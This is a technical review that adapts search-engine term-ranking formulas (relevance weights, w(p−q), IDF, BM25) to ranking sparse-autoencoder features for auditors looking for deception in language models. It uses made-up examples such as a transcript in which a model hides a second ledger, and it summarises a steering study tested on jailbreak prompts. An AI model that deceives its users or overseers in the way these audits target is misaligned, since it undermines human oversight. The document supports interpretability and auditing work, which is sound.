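Relevance feedback is a way to improve a search by revising the query based on results the user has marked as relevant. In *Ranking expansion terms using partial and ostensive evidence*, Ruthven, Lalmas and van Rijsbergen (2002) divide the process into three stages: ranking candidate terms, adding some of them to the query, and weighting the terms for a new search. An auditor with labelled prompts has the same ranking task, with features in place of words, but then reads the chosen features instead of searching with them.

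Robertson (1990), in *On Term Selection for Query Expansion*, argued that choosing terms and weighting them require different formulas, although researchers had sometimes assumed that one formula could do both. A relevance weight is the amount to add to a document's score if the term occurs, and it does not measure how rarely that may happen. A word that occurs in one document in a million can therefore have a very high weight and still almost never affect a search.

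Efthimiadis (1992), in *Interactive Query Expansion and Relevance Feedback for Document Retrieval Systems*, sets out Robertson's alternative. Imagine a system that already scores documents, and add a new term with weight *w*. A share *p* of relevant documents contain the term, so their average score rises by *pw*. The average score of non-relevant documents rises by *qw*. The gap between the two averages therefore grows by:

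$$pw-qw=w(p-q)$$

This is the term's selection value, which is high only if the term is both a strong clue and common enough to matter. The argument assumes that, within each group, the new term occurs independently of the terms already in the query. If the new term merely repeats them, it contributes less than its selection value.

Efthimiadis shows that the two formulas can rank terms very differently. In a search about television transmitters, the eight documents the user had marked as relevant supplied 52 candidate terms. The phrase "television transmitters" occurred in all eight, and in 801 documents across the database. Yet it ranked only 22nd by relevance weight, behind phrases such as "vhf tetrode transmitters" that occurred just once in the database. Multiplying the weight by *p* − *q* reverses this order, giving "television transmitters" a score of about 11.0 and each one-off phrase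 about 1.7.

He then ran 25 searches with real users, who marked the terms they thought useful, and compared their choices with the rankings from six formulas. *w*(*p* − *q*) and a measure based on mutual information (how much knowing one thing reveals about another) did best. The test somewhat favoured *w*(*p* − *q*), because the users chose from lists already in that order and may have paid more attention to the top. Because the test measured users' opinions of the terms, it is closer to an auditor's judgement of features than a test of search results would be.

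Robertson and Spärck Jones recommend a simpler score, *r* × *w*, which they call the offer weight. They suggest adding the top 10 or 20 terms automatically and accept that some will be rubbish, because the good terms will outweigh them. Experiments with the Okapi search system support this approach. In *Okapi at TREC-2*, Robertson, Walker and colleagues selected terms by *w* × *r*/*R*, which gives the same order, and found little difference in average precision between 10 and 25 terms. The best number for individual topics ranged from 3 to 31. An auditor has less reason to accept rubbish features, because each one takes time to read and the good features don't recover that time.

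Sparck Jones (1979), in *Search Term Relevance Weighting Given Little Relevance Information*, found that relevance feedback could be of considerable value even with only one or two relevant documents. This is encouraging for an auditor with only a couple of confirmed lies, but the tasks differ. A searcher's query supplies a short list of words that probably matter, and the system only has to weight them. An auditor scoring a whole dictionary of features has no such list, and with two deceptive prompts a great many features will fire on both by chance. Restricting the search first, for example to features that fire on the lie itself, would make the tasks more alike.

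Auditors may also be unsure which replies are deceptive. Ruthven and colleagues let users rate documents from 0 to 10 and counted a document rated 5 as half a relevant document. An auditor could likewise count a reply as half deceptive if half the judges consider it a lie. In Ruthven's experiments, searchers preferred the terms suggested by the new ranking, but the ranking also gave more weight to recently marked documents, so the partial ratings may not explain the preference.

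### Three features and three scores

The following made-up example uses 200 prompts, 100 of them deceptive. Features A and B were described earlier, and feature C fires on nearly everything.

| Feature | Deceptive prompts | Honest prompts | w | r × w | w(p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 3.26 | 195 | 1.79 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2.24 | 9 | 0.09 |
| C | 98 | 80 | 2.31 | 226 | 0.42 |

The relevance weight ranks A first but gives B and C nearly equal scores, although B fires on four prompts and C on 178. The offer weight ranks C first. The selection value ranks A first by a wide margin.

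C scores well on the offer weight because that score counts how often a feature fires on deceptive prompts and subtracts nothing for firing on honest ones. Firing on honest prompts does lower C's *w*, but not enough to offset its firing on 98 deceptive prompts, compared with A's 60. The selection value multiplies C's *w* by 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 and A's by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so A scores more than four times as high as C.

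The offer weight, *r* × *w*, works in a library because *q* is tiny there. In Efthimiadis's search, even "television transmitters" occurred in only about 0.03% of the database. Subtracting 0.0003 from *p* barely changes it, so *r* × *w* and the full formula, *w*(*p* − *q*), give practically the same order. In a contrast set, half the prompts are honest and resemble the deceptive ones, so *q* can be 0.8. The offer weight then promotes features for grammar, formatting and anything else the prompts share. An auditor should use the full formula, which needs no more data.

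The relevance weight can also fail by giving high scores to features that never fire. Suppose the contrast set has 20 deceptive prompts and 1,000 honest ones. A feature that fires on none of them gets a weight of 3.89, purely because of the 0.5s, while a feature with A's firing rates gets only 3.32. In a large dictionary, most features may be silent on the contrast set, and these would fill the top of the list. Text search avoids this because it takes its candidate terms from relevant documents, so each has occurred at least once. The selection value also avoids it, since *p* − *q* is zero for a feature that never fires.

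The product can also give a high score to a feature that fires less often on deceptive prompts than on honest ones. A feature that fires on 5 deceptive prompts and 60 honest ones has a weight of −3.26, and *p* − *q* is −0.55. Multiplying the two negative numbers gives 1.79, exactly A's score. The auditor should therefore keep the sign of *w* beside the score and list the two kinds of feature separately. Features that fire less often during deception may also be worth reading, but for a different question.

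### Scores in use on model features

Researchers who rank model features have mostly used simpler scores. The simplest is the frequency difference, *p* − *q*, which Jiang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used to compare how often features fired. It is easy to interpret and has no constant to choose, but it gives a gap between 98% and 80% the same score as a gap between 18% and 0%.

The mean difference subtracts a feature's average value on honest prompts from its average on deceptive ones. Unlike the frequency difference, it accounts for how strongly a feature fires, but a few extreme values can dominate it. If A has a value of 1.5 whenever it fires, its mean difference is 0.83. A feature that fires on one deceptive prompt with a value of 100, and on nothing else, has a mean difference of 1.0 and ranks above A.

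Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, compares firing rates with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For one feature, the formula is:

$$\text{JSD}=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty about whether the feature will fire. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two sets a prompt is drawn from. The divergence is how much we learn, on average, about which set the prompt came from by seeing whether the feature fires. It is zero if the feature fires at the same rate in both sets and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it fires on every prompt in one set and none in the other.

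The Jensen–Shannon divergence is closely related to Robertson's selection value, *w*(*p* − *q*). Without the 0.5s, the selection value is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the firing rates, taken in both directions. When the rates are close, this sum is about eight times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This also helps explain why Efthimiadis found that *w*(*p* − *q*) and the mutual-information measure produced similar lists.

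Adding a feature D, which fires on 15 deceptive prompts and no honest ones, shows where these scores part from the frequency difference.

| Feature | Deceptive | Honest | Frequency difference | w(p − q) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 0.55 | 1.79 | 0.195 |
| C | 98 | 80 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.047 |
| D | 15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.055 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.014 |

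The frequency difference ranks C above D, and the other two scores reverse that order. D looks like the better use of an auditor's time, because it fires on a small group of deceptive prompts and few if any others, while C fires on almost everything. All three scores agree on A and B, and in a real contrast set they would probably agree on most of the top features.

To steer the model, Morise estimates how a small push on the model's activations would change the divergence from a target set of texts, rather than sorting features by their divergence. It then builds a set of features one at a time, adding the one that helps most given those already chosen. Because each choice depends on the earlier ones, the method does not rely on the assumption that features are useful independently.

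In a safety experiment, Morise used 7,916 unsafe and 7,916 safe responses to harmful requests to choose ten features in Llama 3.1 8B. The model, steered with these features, then responded to 100 jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 5 on eleven safety measures. Morise's method had the best overall results in the comparison, which included the unsteered model. Its average harmlessness score was 4.86, and the lowest was 4.47.

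Four of the ten chosen features responded to safety-related content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal, such as "I cannot provide a". The other six responded to phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". The top features also didn't have to fire much more often on one side of the comparison than the other. A set of features that steers well can include some that reveal little about the behaviour when read individually, so success at steering is weak evidence that a score would suit an auditor. The firing rates also come from responses that Llama read but another model wrote.

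One of Morise's baselines divides the absolute mean difference by the sum of the feature's variances in the two sets. Variance is in squared units, so if a feature's values all doubled, the difference would double, the variances would quadruple, and the score would halve. Other things being equal, the formula therefore gives higher scores to features with small values. Dividing by a standard deviation would adjust for spread without this bias.

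Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried several ways to combine frequency and strength. The companion page, *Method*, defines them using three quantities for each set of prompts: the feature's firing rate *f*, its mean value over all prompts *m*, and its mean value over only the prompts where it fires *c*. A plus sign marks the target set and a minus sign marks the contrasting set.

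| Score | Formula (without the tiny constants that prevent division by zero) |
|---|---|
| Frequency | f⁺ − f⁻, or zero if negative |
| Magnitude | (c⁺ − c⁻) / c⁻ |
| Mean difference | m⁺ − m⁻ |
| Power | (m⁺ − m⁻) / m⁺ × (f⁺)^α |
| Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean of frequency and magnitude |
| Additive | Average of frequency and magnitude |

The power score is Gerlach's own proposal. Its exponent, α, sets how much common features gain over rare ones, so choosing α means deciding how far to trust a feature that has fired only a few times. Suppose A, B and C all have a value of 1 whenever they fire. With α = 1, the power score equals the frequency difference, so the order is A, C, B. With α = 0.5, B scores 0.20 and passes C, which scores 0.18. With α = 0, B comes first because it never fires on an honest prompt.

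The scores that use magnitude work less well on this example. A fires equally strongly on deceptive and honest prompts, so its magnitude score is zero. This makes its harmonic mean zero too, even though A fires twelve times as often on deceptive prompts. B never fires on honest prompts, so it has no average strength there. If the code treats that average as zero, the formula divides by a tiny constant and gives B an enormous magnitude score, which also puts B at the top of the additive ranking. An auditor who wants to use magnitude should first require a minimum number of firings on each type of prompt.

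Gerlach tested the whole method by steering Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards basic emotions such as anger, and by steering Gemma towards the broader concepts in the AxBench benchmark. The method did better than comparable methods that need no training. The choice of ranking score substantially affected how many relevant features reached the list and how well steering worked. Gerlach suggests that users can merge the top features from several scores instead of relying on one.

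These results depend on a selection step as well as the ranking. After scoring, Gerlach's method identifies which tokens each feature makes more likely, and a language model selects the features whose tokens fit the concept. In pilot runs, a permissive prompt led the language model to invent far-fetched links between tokens and concepts, while a strict one led it to discard features that looked important. A test based on tokens also suits anger better than deception, because anger has its own vocabulary, while a model can deceive someone in ordinary words.

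Morise's comparisons and the scores on Gerlach's page include neither the relevance weight nor *w*(*p* − *q*). Their targets were safe responses, question types, emotions and other concepts, not features that judges had marked as relevant to a deception audit. The support for using *w*(*p* − *q*) in such an audit comes from its derivation and from tests with words in library searches. That is enough to prefer it to *r* × *w*, which can be shown arithmetically to fail on balanced prompts, but not to the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the plain frequency difference. An auditor can compute *w*(*p* − *q*), the divergence and the frequency difference from the same four counts and see how many of the top 200 features differ between them.

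## Weighting features by rarity and activation strength

The relevance weight compares deceptive prompts with honest ones, so an auditor needs examples of both. Sometimes the auditor has only one suspicious transcript, with thousands of features firing on it and nothing to compare it with. Search engines have this problem with almost every query, because the user has not yet marked any results as relevant. They usually solve it by giving rare terms more weight than common ones, using inverse document frequency (IDF). BM25 also adjusts for how often a term occurs in a text and how long the text is.

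Since 2025, several research groups have applied these formulas to SAE features, often with good results. But they ranked texts, images or mathematical statements, so their results show that rare features help distinguish such items, not that rare features matter more in a safety audit.

### Inverse document frequency

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a term's specificity should depend on how people use the term, and measured specificity by the number of documents containing it. Librarians usually judge specificity by how narrow a term's meaning is, so they call "cocoa" more specific than "beverage". In one test collection, the word stem "flow" occurred in 144 of 200 documents, so a search for it barely narrows the collection, however precise its meaning.

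Giving common terms less weight than rare ones worked much better than deleting them from queries. In Spärck Jones's tests, deletion lowered the highest recall a search could reach by at least 30%, and in one collection from 75% to 25%, because many relevant documents matched the query only on common terms. With weighting, a term in 90 of the 200 documents got a weight of 2, and a term in three of them got a weight of 7. This simple change improved results on all three test collections, by about as much as any other method researchers had tried on them, including carefully built thesauri.

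If *N* is the number of documents and *n* is the number that contain the term, the modern version of the weight is ln(*N*/*n*). Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, shows that almost the same formula follows from the relevance weight. The relevance weight is the sum of two parts, one for relevant texts and one for non-relevant texts:

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

Without judgements, nobody knows *p*, the share of relevant texts that contain the term. The usual formula with its added 0.5s then amounts to assuming that *p* is one half, which makes the first part zero. To estimate *q*, the system treats the whole collection as non-relevant, which is nearly true when a search has a few relevant texts among a million. This leaves:

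$$\text{IDF}=\ln\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

An auditor can calculate IDF for features by running a set of background texts through the model and counting the texts on which each feature fires. The table shows IDF for three features, using 10,000 background texts. The last column uses a common variant, ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)), which is always positive.

| Texts on which the feature fires | BM25's IDF | Always-positive IDF |
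|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| 200 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| 8,500 | −1.73 | 0.16 |

The two versions of IDF differ only for very common features. BM25's IDF is negative for any feature that fires on more than half the texts, so in a search, a text's score drops when it contains such a common term from the query. Robertson traces this to the assumption that *p*, the probability that a relevant text contains the term, is always one half. A term that occurs in 85% of all texts probably occurs in far more than half of the relevant ones too.

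Negative IDF values cause more trouble if an auditor multiplies another score by them. Suppose the third feature fires on 98% of deceptive prompts and 80% of honest ones, a difference of 0.18. Multiplying by −1.73 gives −0.31, which ranks it below features that never fire. A feature with the same IDF but a difference of −0.18 would get +0.31 and move up the list. An auditor should therefore use the always-positive version of IDF, which still gives the common feature almost no weight but doesn't reverse the score's sign.

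### From IDF to BM25

IDF depends only on how many texts contain a term. BM25 also uses the number of times the term occurs in the text being scored. Its derivation assumes that a text either is or is not about the concept a term stands for. Nobody can observe this directly, but each occurrence of the term is evidence for it. The first occurrence is usually the strongest evidence, and each later one adds less. Robertson gives the formula for one term's contribution, where *tf* is the number of occurrences, *dl* is the length of the text and *avdl* is the average length:

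$$\text{IDF}\times\frac{(k_1+1)\,tf}{tf+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)}$$

The constant *k*₁ controls how quickly extra occurrences of a term stop raising its score. In a text of average length with *k*₁ = 1.5, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two multiply it by 1.43, five by 1.92 and twenty by 2.33. The multiplier can't exceed *k*₁ + 1, which is 2.5 here, so no term can dominate the score by repetition alone. If *k*₁ is zero, the multiplier is 1 for any term that appears, no matter how often.

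The constant *b* sets how strongly BM25 corrects for text length, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). A long text may be wordy, in which case its counts should shrink in proportion to its length, or it may cover more material, in which case they should not shrink. Values of *b* between 0 and 1 are a compromise between these two cases. With *b* = 0.75, two occurrences multiply the IDF by 1.08 in a text twice the average length and by 1.70 in one half the average length.

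The next table applies the formula to a made-up transcript of average length in which a model hides a second ledger. It uses the same three background counts, *k*₁ = 1.5 and the always-positive IDF. The sum of each feature's values over all tokens replaces the word count.

| Feature | Background texts | Sum of values | Multiplier | IDF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden accounts | 10 | 2 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 9.8 |
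| Secrecy | 200 | 5 | 1.92 | 3.91 | 7.5 |
| Polite prose | 8,500 | 40 | 2.41 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

Sorting by the sum of values would rank polite prose first by a wide margin. BM25 reverses the order, mostly because of IDF. The multipliers range only from 1.43 to 2.41, while the IDFs differ by a factor of more than 40.

### Activations in place of word counts

The sum is only one way to replace term frequency. Clavié and colleagues take the square root of a feature's summed values over all the tokens in a text. They found that using the maximum instead of the sum made results slightly but consistently worse. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, a study of images, Han, Park and Seo (2026) add up each feature's values over an image's 729 patches and keep only the 16 features with the largest totals. They measure an image's length by adding up the values of all the remaining features, so an image with more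 activation counts as longer.

Unlike word counts, activations have no natural unit. If one SAE produces values ten times as large as another, a *k*₁ of 1.5 will make nearly every feature reach its ceiling in the first SAE but few in the second. This may be why Han and colleagues use 1.5, a standard value for words, while Clavié and colleagues' method defaults to 8. An auditor should check the typical size of the summed activations before choosing *k*₁.

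Summing activations favours features that fire weakly on many tokens, but the square root and saturation reduce this effect. If a persistent feature has a sum of 50 and one that fires once has a sum of 8, their square roots are 7.1 and 2.8. Saturation with a *k*₁ of 8 turns these into multipliers of 4.2 and 2.4. The persistent feature's advantage falls from more than six times to less than twice, which is useful if the lie is in one clause of a long reply.

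The length correction does not affect IDF, which counts a text if the feature fires on it even once. A feature that fires at random on 0.6% of tokens therefore has an IDF of 1.05 on 50-token texts but −6.14 on 1,024-token texts. For this reason, an auditor should use background texts about as long as the transcript.

### How often features fire

IDF works well for words partly because a few words occur nearly everywhere and most are rare. Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on.

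Clavié and colleagues counted how often SAE features occurred in MS MARCO, a large collection of passages for testing search, and found a pattern roughly similar to that of word frequencies. However, a large group of features fired on almost everything, and below that group, frequencies fell more slowly than those of words.

They then tried deleting the most common features, much as Spärck Jones had tried with words. Removing the top 1% (327 features) lowered their measure of search quality by only 1%, but removing the top 5% lowered it by 4.7%, and the top 10% by 8.3%. The few most common features therefore seem nearly useless for telling texts apart, but many other common ones still help. An auditor who wants to shorten a list should reduce the weight of common features instead of deleting all those above a cutoff.

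Han and colleagues found even more uneven frequencies in images. Depending on the dataset, between 0.25% and 1.83% of the features in use fired on more than half the images. But they counted after cutting the active features in each image from about 3,100 (of 18,432) to 16, so the cut must explain part of the pattern.

The pattern depends on the SAE being sparse. When Han and colleagues let 16 features fire on each patch of a set of bird photographs, the top search result was correct 50.8% of the time. With 128 features per patch, this fell to 3.8%. They attribute the drop to almost every feature firing somewhere in almost every image, so that IDF can't separate rare features from common ones. Very long transcripts could have the same effect in an audit, even if few features fire on each token.

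### BM25 over features in text search

Clavié and colleagues ran the main test of BM25 on features in text search, comparing it with three search models' own scoring methods on 15 datasets. They measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant texts appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Search model | Model's own scoring | BM25 over its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
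| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |

Contriever and Nomic each compress a text into a single vector, which loses detail that the features can recover. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token, and switching to BM25 made it worse. Tuning could account for Nomic's gain of 0.005. The table uses constants tuned for each dataset, and in a separate comparison over 14 of the datasets, tuning added 0.009 to Nomic's average.

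In the same study, the method scored only 0.245 on features from BERT, a general language model not trained for search, while ordinary BM25 on words scored 0.419. So the good results depended partly on the other models' search training. This limits what an auditor can conclude, because the chat models that auditors study usually lack such training.

On five datasets, BM25 over Nomic's features averaged 0.582, while a plain dot product, which multiplies matching feature values and adds them up, averaged 0.381. The comparison removes IDF, saturation and length correction all at once, so it does not show how much IDF contributed. For SPLADE, a model that learns its own weights for words, the dot product did better than BM25, scoring 0.568 against 0.455. SPLADE's training already discourages very common terms, so a formula that reduces their weight is less necessary.

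Park, Kim and Ko (2025) had earlier tried a similar method, concept-level sparse retrieval, in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*. They ran an SAE on the single vector that a search model produces for each passage, then scored the features with IDF, saturation and length correction. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average across queries of one divided by the position of the first correct result, counting only the top ten results. Their method scored 0.368, about twice as high as BM25 on words (0.183) but below the original model (0.411).

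### Rarity weighting by itself

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of IDF. The paper matches items across systems that describe the same things differently, such as a theorem written in two proof languages or a category in two databases. It uses general language models, so its results are more relevant to an audit than results from search models.

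SAE-IDF averages each feature's values over an item's tokens, multiplies the average by the feature's IDF and compares items by the cosine similarity of their feature vectors. It doesn't apply saturation or correct for length. In one task, Gemma 2 9B processed statements in the proof language Lean 4, and the method had to find the same statements in another language, Metamath. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks.

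| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| SAE features without IDF | 0.095 |
| Random dictionary with IDF | 0.146 |
| The model's own activations | 0.210 |
| SAE features with IDF | 0.661 |

The random dictionary has the same number of features as the SAE and about the same number firing per token, but its directions are random. Its low score shows that sparse codes and IDF are not enough by themselves. Without IDF, the learned features were also useless here and did worse than the raw activations.

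IDF helped most on this task. For matching programs across programming languages, it raised the score only from 0.449 to 0.464, and with Llama 3.1 8B the score fell slightly. Programs that do the same thing often share variable names, so common features lower the score less.

Yang and colleagues also looked at which features produced the matches. Without IDF, a feature labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the top five contributors in 99% of the correct matches they examined. It fires on 99% of the tokens in a large general text collection, so it doesn't help distinguish one item from another. In one case, the correct match for the Chinese word for "fee" was the English "fee for conference". Without IDF, the notation feature contributed most to the similarity and the correct match ranked 40th. Adding IDF moved it to first, with a feature for fees and payments contributing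 88% of the similarity.

IDF mattered much less in Han and colleagues' image searches. On most datasets, replacing BM25 scoring with a plain dot product changed the results of their method, BM25-V, by no more than 2%. They suggest that keeping only the 16 strongest features in each image already removes the common ones. This can't be the full explanation, because some features still fired on more than half the images after the cut. Still, an auditor who reads only the strongest few features on a transcript should probably check whether IDF changes the list before relying on it.

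### What carries over to an audit

These experiments measured whether features helped to find the right text, image or statement. An auditor needs to find the right features, and a feature that is excellent for retrieval can be useless in an audit. When Yang and colleagues matched one pair of statements, the feature for floor and rounding operations contributed most. That feature identifies the theorem but is of no interest to someone looking for deception.

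A feature also has the same IDF whether the auditor is looking for deception, bias or dangerous help. In a search engine, the query specifies what to look for, but an auditor who sorts a whole dictionary by IDF has no query. Features that never fire would then rank highest, as they can with the relevance weight. IDF is therefore useful only after the list has been narrowed in some other way, such as by keeping only features that fire on the suspicious reply.

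One finding that does carry over is that a few features fire on almost every input and can dominate a comparison based on raw activations. Researchers have now found this in search models, general language models and image models, so an auditor should expect it in any SAE.

One experiment comes closer to an auditor's work, because people had to read the features. Park and colleagues gave annotators the labels of the features active on a passage, with strengths adjusted by IDF, and asked them to pick that passage out of ten. The annotators chose correctly 94.3% of the time. Park and colleagues used IDF partly because they had noticed that very common features tended to be abstract and hard to interpret. But they report accuracy only for lists with IDF, so its contribution is unknown. The other nine passages were random, which makes the task much easier than telling a lie from an honest mistake.

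### When to use IDF

An auditor with a well-matched contrast set does not need a separate IDF factor, because the relevance weight already includes one. Its second term, ln((1 − *q*)/*q*), is the IDF of a feature among honest prompts. For a feature that fires on 60% of deceptive prompts and 5% of honest ones, this term contributes 2.94 of the total 3.35. Multiplying the total by a background IDF would count rarity twice, and could rank a safety feature too low because it fires often.

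IDF is most useful when the auditor has suspicious transcripts but no honest ones to compare them with. The auditor can list the features that fire on the suspicious replies, score them with BM25 as in the ledger example, and start with the highest-scoring ones. The list will still mix features for the topic with features for the behaviour, so it is mainly useful for suggesting what a contrast set should test.

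IDF also suits searching a large log of conversations for replies similar to a known lie. The features active on the lie serve as the query, and BM25 ranks the logged replies. The published experiments apply much more directly to this task because the auditor is ranking texts rather than features. The auditor can add any further lies the search finds to the contrast set.

### Choosing the background corpus

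The choice of background texts can matter as much as the decision to use IDF. Yang and colleagues repeated the Metamath task with IDFs from three sources.

| Source of the IDF | Score |
|---|---|
| The statements being searched | 0.661 |
| 3,000 other theorems from Metamath's library | 0.588 |
| Firing rates on general text | 0.190 |

Features for mathematical notation are fairly rare in general text, so the third IDF gives them high weights even though every candidate statement contains them. The third IDF is also based on counts of tokens rather than whole items, so the choice of text may not explain the entire drop. The result for the library theorems shows that the background text doesn't have to include the items being ranked if it resembles them. On a similar task with another proof language, HOL Light, using the library as background worked slightly better than using the candidates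 (0.906 against 0.898).

For an audit, the best background is probably a sample of ordinary conversations on the same subject, in the same format and of similar length, run through the same model and SAE. If the suspicious transcript is about accounting, comparing it with ordinary accounting conversations will lower the rank of common accounting features and leave whatever is unusual about the transcript near the top, whereas a background of web pages would make every accounting feature look rare. The public firing rates that come with many SAEs are convenient, but they are usually computed per token on general text, so they have both of the problems in the Metamath test.

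The background should also contain little of the behaviour the auditor is looking for, because IDF treats every background conversation as non-relevant. Suppose a feature fires on 60% of deceptive conversations and 1% of honest ones. In 10,000 honest conversations it fires on about 100, for an IDF of 4.59. If the model deceives people in 30% of the background conversations, the feature fires on about 1,870 of them and its IDF falls to 1.47. A background of the model's own conversations is therefore less useful for detecting deception when the model deceives often. An auditor who suspects widespread deception can run the same conversations through an earlier version of the model, if one is available, or have people check a sample before using it as the background.

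## Where frequency-based rankings mislead

The scores described so far all start by counting where features fire. They can rank an irrelevant feature too high by chance, or because it detects a word that deceptive replies happen to contain. They can also rank a relevant feature too low because it fires on nearly everything, fires too rarely to stand out, or doesn't fire when a more specific feature fires in its place.

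### Lucky features

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with deception and fires on 4 of 200 prompts, half of which are deceptive. The chance that all four are deceptive is:

$$\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\frac{98}{198}\times\frac{97}{197}\approx 0.06$$

If a dictionary contains 10,000 features like this, about 600 of them will fire only on deceptive prompts. These 600 will tie for first place if an auditor sorts features by precision, here the share of a feature's firings that fall on deceptive prompts. With a budget of 200 inspections, the auditor can check only a third of them.

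Feature B in the earlier example had these counts. The table gives the *p*-value for each of the four features, which is the chance that an irrelevant feature with the same number of firings would favour the deceptive side at least as strongly.

| Feature | Deceptive prompts | Honest prompts | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | below 10⁻¹² |
| D | 15 | 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 98 | 80 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
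| B | 4 | 0 | 0.06 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of features. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole dictionary below 5%, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the individual features' chances. For 131,072 features the threshold is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷, and only A passes. A feature that never fires on an honest prompt would have to fire on at least 20 deceptive ones to pass.

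B could never pass, because a feature with four firings can't have a *p*-value below 0.06. The auditor can therefore drop features with too few firings to pass before looking at which prompts are deceptive, and count only the rest as tests. If 10,000 features remain, the threshold rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 17 deceptive prompts are enough.

False discovery rate (FDR) control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false finds among the selected features, not the chance of having any. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the *m* features by *p*-value and finds the last rank *i* at which:

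$$p_i\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

It then selects every feature up to that rank. With 10,000 features and a target *q* of 10%, selecting 100 features requires the hundredth-smallest *p*-value to be at most 0.001. At that threshold, 10,000 irrelevant features would produce about ten false finds, which is 10% of the 100 selected. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive correlation, but an auditor can't be sure that either is true.

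A simpler check is to shuffle the "deceptive" and "honest" labels at random, rank the features again and repeat this many times. If the real ranking has 50 features above some score and the shuffled ones average 30, most of the 50 probably scored that high by chance. Shuffling keeps the correlations between features intact. If the prompts come in pairs, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs.

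These corrections matter when the auditor wants to report a feature as a finding, not when choosing which features to read. A feature with a 1% chance of being relevant can still be worth reading, even though most such features would fail a test at an FDR of 10%. The best evidence for a finding comes from new prompts. If the 600 lucky features each fired on four prompts in a second set of 200, only about 36 would look perfect again, and only about two would still look perfect after a third set.

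### Comparing features with artificial copies

Knockoffs can control the FDR when features are correlated. Enkhbayar (2025) applied them to SAE features in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The method makes an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that preserves the feature's correlations with the other features. It makes these copies without using the labels, so they give no information about the labels beyond what the real features already give.

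A classifier then learns to predict the labels from the real features and the copies together. Each feature's score *W* is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of features with very negative scores estimates how many irrelevant ones have very positive scores. For a threshold *t*, let *B*(*t*) be the number of features that score −*t* or lower and *A*(*t*) the number that score *t* or higher. The method uses the smallest threshold that satisfies this condition, and selects every feature that reaches it:

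$$1+B(t)\le q\,A(t)$$

Enkhbayar ran 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews through Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and looked for features that indicate whether a review is positive. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many for the method to handle with so few sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 of them, or about 25%. By the method's formula, at most 11 features could have scored as far below zero as the selected ones scored above it.

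The method doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because it limits false finds among the selected features but can miss real ones. If two features carry the same information about sentiment, the classifier may give most of the weight to one and leave the other out, though an auditor would want to read both. The limit on false finds also depends on the copies matching the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, which is a poor match for features that are zero on most texts.

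The filter is a bigger problem for an audit. It removed 98% of the dictionary before the test began, and it favoured features that fire often or strongly. One of the best features that passed fired on only 5% of sentences, so informative features can fire fairly rarely. But a feature that fires on only a handful of prompts would seldom have a high enough average to pass. An auditor could instead apply knockoffs to the top few hundred features in a ranking, if the ranking and the knockoff test use different prompts.

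### Features that detect telltale words

A feature that passes all these tests may still respond to wording instead of behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that seem to represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They compared passages of step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text and ranked features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average activations on the two kinds of text divided by its standard deviation. They kept up to 100 candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset, all of which had passed a Bonferroni-corrected test.

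Their token-injection test works as follows:

1. Find the words or short phrases that most strongly activate the candidate in the reasoning passages.
2. Insert a few of them into web text, for example three tokens in a 64-token passage.
3. Measure how much the feature's activation rises. The inserted words don't turn the passage into reasoning, so a large rise means that the words alone can activate the feature.

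Across six models, between 43% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly (a *d* of 0.2 or more). The share that responded strongly (0.8 or more) ranged from 1% to 66% and was lowest in the two Gemma 2 models. Both sets of figures may be somewhat high, because the team tried eight ways of inserting the words and counted whichever had the largest effect.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with two other ranking scores, AUC and the frequency ratio. The frequency ratio divides a feature's firing rate on reasoning passages by its firing rate on web text, after adding 0.01 to each.

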